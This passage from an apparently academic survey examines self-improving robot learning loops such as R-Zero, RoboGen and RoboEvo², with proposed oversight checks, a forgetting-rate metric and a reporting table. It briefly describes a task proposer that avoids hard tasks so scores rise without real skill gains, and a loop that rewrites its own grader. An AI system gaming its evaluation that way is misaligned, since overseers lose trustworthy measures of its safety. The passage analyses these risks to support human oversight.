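A fixed proposer is one reason to expect a loop's progress to level off. If the loop can change its proposer, that reason disappears. Let $J^{*}(\phi)$ be the best score that practice with proposer $\phi$ can lead to, and $\phi_0$ the original proposer. Then

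$$\max_{\phi} J^{*}(\phi) \;\ge\; J^{*}(\phi_0),$$

because the system could always keep the original. Schaul makes this argument about agents that modify themselves, but adds that the learning process may get in the way. R-Zero's proposer had the freedom to improve and instead lost much of its variety by the second round. The word "recursive" therefore doesn't justify a forecast of endless growth. It removes one reason to expect a plateau, while other fixed parts, such as the simulator, may still cause one.

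The label matters in a more practical way once a robot is at work. RoboGen's training ends before deployment, so developers can test the finished policies and deploy them unchanged. If a robot keeps learning in someone's home, the original test becomes a less reliable guide to its behaviour with every update. Nguyen and colleagues report that existing safety standards are written for robots with fixed behaviour and provide no clear way to recertify one that changes. There is also no agreed way to audit such changes, and it isn't clear whether the manufacturer or the operator is responsible for harm caused by behaviour the robot developed by itself.

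Proposed checks include limiting the size of each update, trying the update in a simulator, confirming that no safety-critical skill has become worse, and comparing any new goals with what the operator wants. People should always be able to pause the learning or restore an earlier version. Which checks matter most depends on what the loop can change.

*The policy.* Even if the tasks and grader stay fixed, an update can damage an old skill. Nguyen and colleagues measure this with a forgetting rate,

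$$\frac{1}{\lvert K\rvert}\sum_{i \in K}\Big[\max_{k' \le k} a_i(k') - a_i(k)\Big],$$

where $K$ is the set of skills the robot has already mastered and $a_i(k)$ is its success rate at skill $i$ after update $k$. Take a robot with ten such skills. An update leaves nine of them at their best level, but the robot now stops on contact with a person 90% of the time instead of 99%. The forgetting rate is only 0.9 percentage points, though nobody should accept the update. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want a protected list of skills that no update may make worse, and know of no humanoid robot that enforces one. RoboEvo²'s rule of keeping a policy update if it raises the overall success rate wouldn't be enough.

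If the proposer, the component that chooses a robot's tasks, avoids the ones the robot does badly, the robot's success rate may rise without its skills improving. Developers need to test the robot on tasks it didn't choose. They also need to review the proposed tasks, because even attempting a task can be dangerous with a physical robot.

If the loop rewrites its own grader, someone has to keep a test outside the loop and check that the new grader still reflects what people want.

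*Stored programs and training code* are easier to inspect than weights, since engineers can compare two versions line by line and restore the old one. But they are also easy to share, and Chen, Wang and Qu warn that a corrupted skill in a shared library can spread, whereas developers can undo a bad weight update. A robot that downloads new skills may therefore need checks even if it has learned nothing itself.

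These checks become more important as robots generate more of their own data, rewards and tasks, a general trend that Nguyen and colleagues describe. Each step removes a point at which a person would have looked at the result. A bounded system with a poor grader can still be dangerous. The label can help people choose which checks to run first, but it can't show that a robot is safe.

### A plain form of report

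Developers could avoid much of the argument over definitions by reporting what changed, who or what supplied the signal used to judge whether the change was good, and what came from outside the loop.

| System | What changed | Whose signal | Outside input |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGen | A separate policy for each sub-task it learned by reinforcement learning | GPT-4's reward code | GPT-4, object files, a physics engine, the developers' prompts |
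| SIMA 2 in ASKA | The agent's weights and the text in the task setter's prompt | Gemini's scores, under a rubric adjusted to human preferences | Gemini, the game, earlier human gameplay |
| R-Zero | The weights of the proposer and the solver | The solver's most common answer for the solver; the solver's success rate for the proposer | The base model and fixed reward formulas |
| WoVR in LIBERO | The policy and the learned simulator | A network trained to recognise success | Human-chosen tasks, one demonstration of each, 2,500 attempts in LIBERO |
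| RoboEvo² on LIBERO-PRO | The policy, stored programs, notes and routing rules | A success check for each task | GPT-6 Astra, human demonstrations, human-chosen tasks |

This form would be particularly useful for claims about learning without human help. Liu and colleagues also tested RoboEvo² on a Unitree G1-D, a physical two-armed robot. A policy trained on 120 automatically collected recordings succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 80% for one trained on 200 human demonstrations. Each policy had 40 trials, so the difference is only two successes, but matching the human demonstrations is still a good result. The automatic collection still needed some human work. When the robot failed, an operator put it and the objects back roughly where they had been before the failure, and the coding agent then looked for a repair. The operator never demonstrated the correct movement, so the corrections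 came from the system, but a report should list the resets under outside input.
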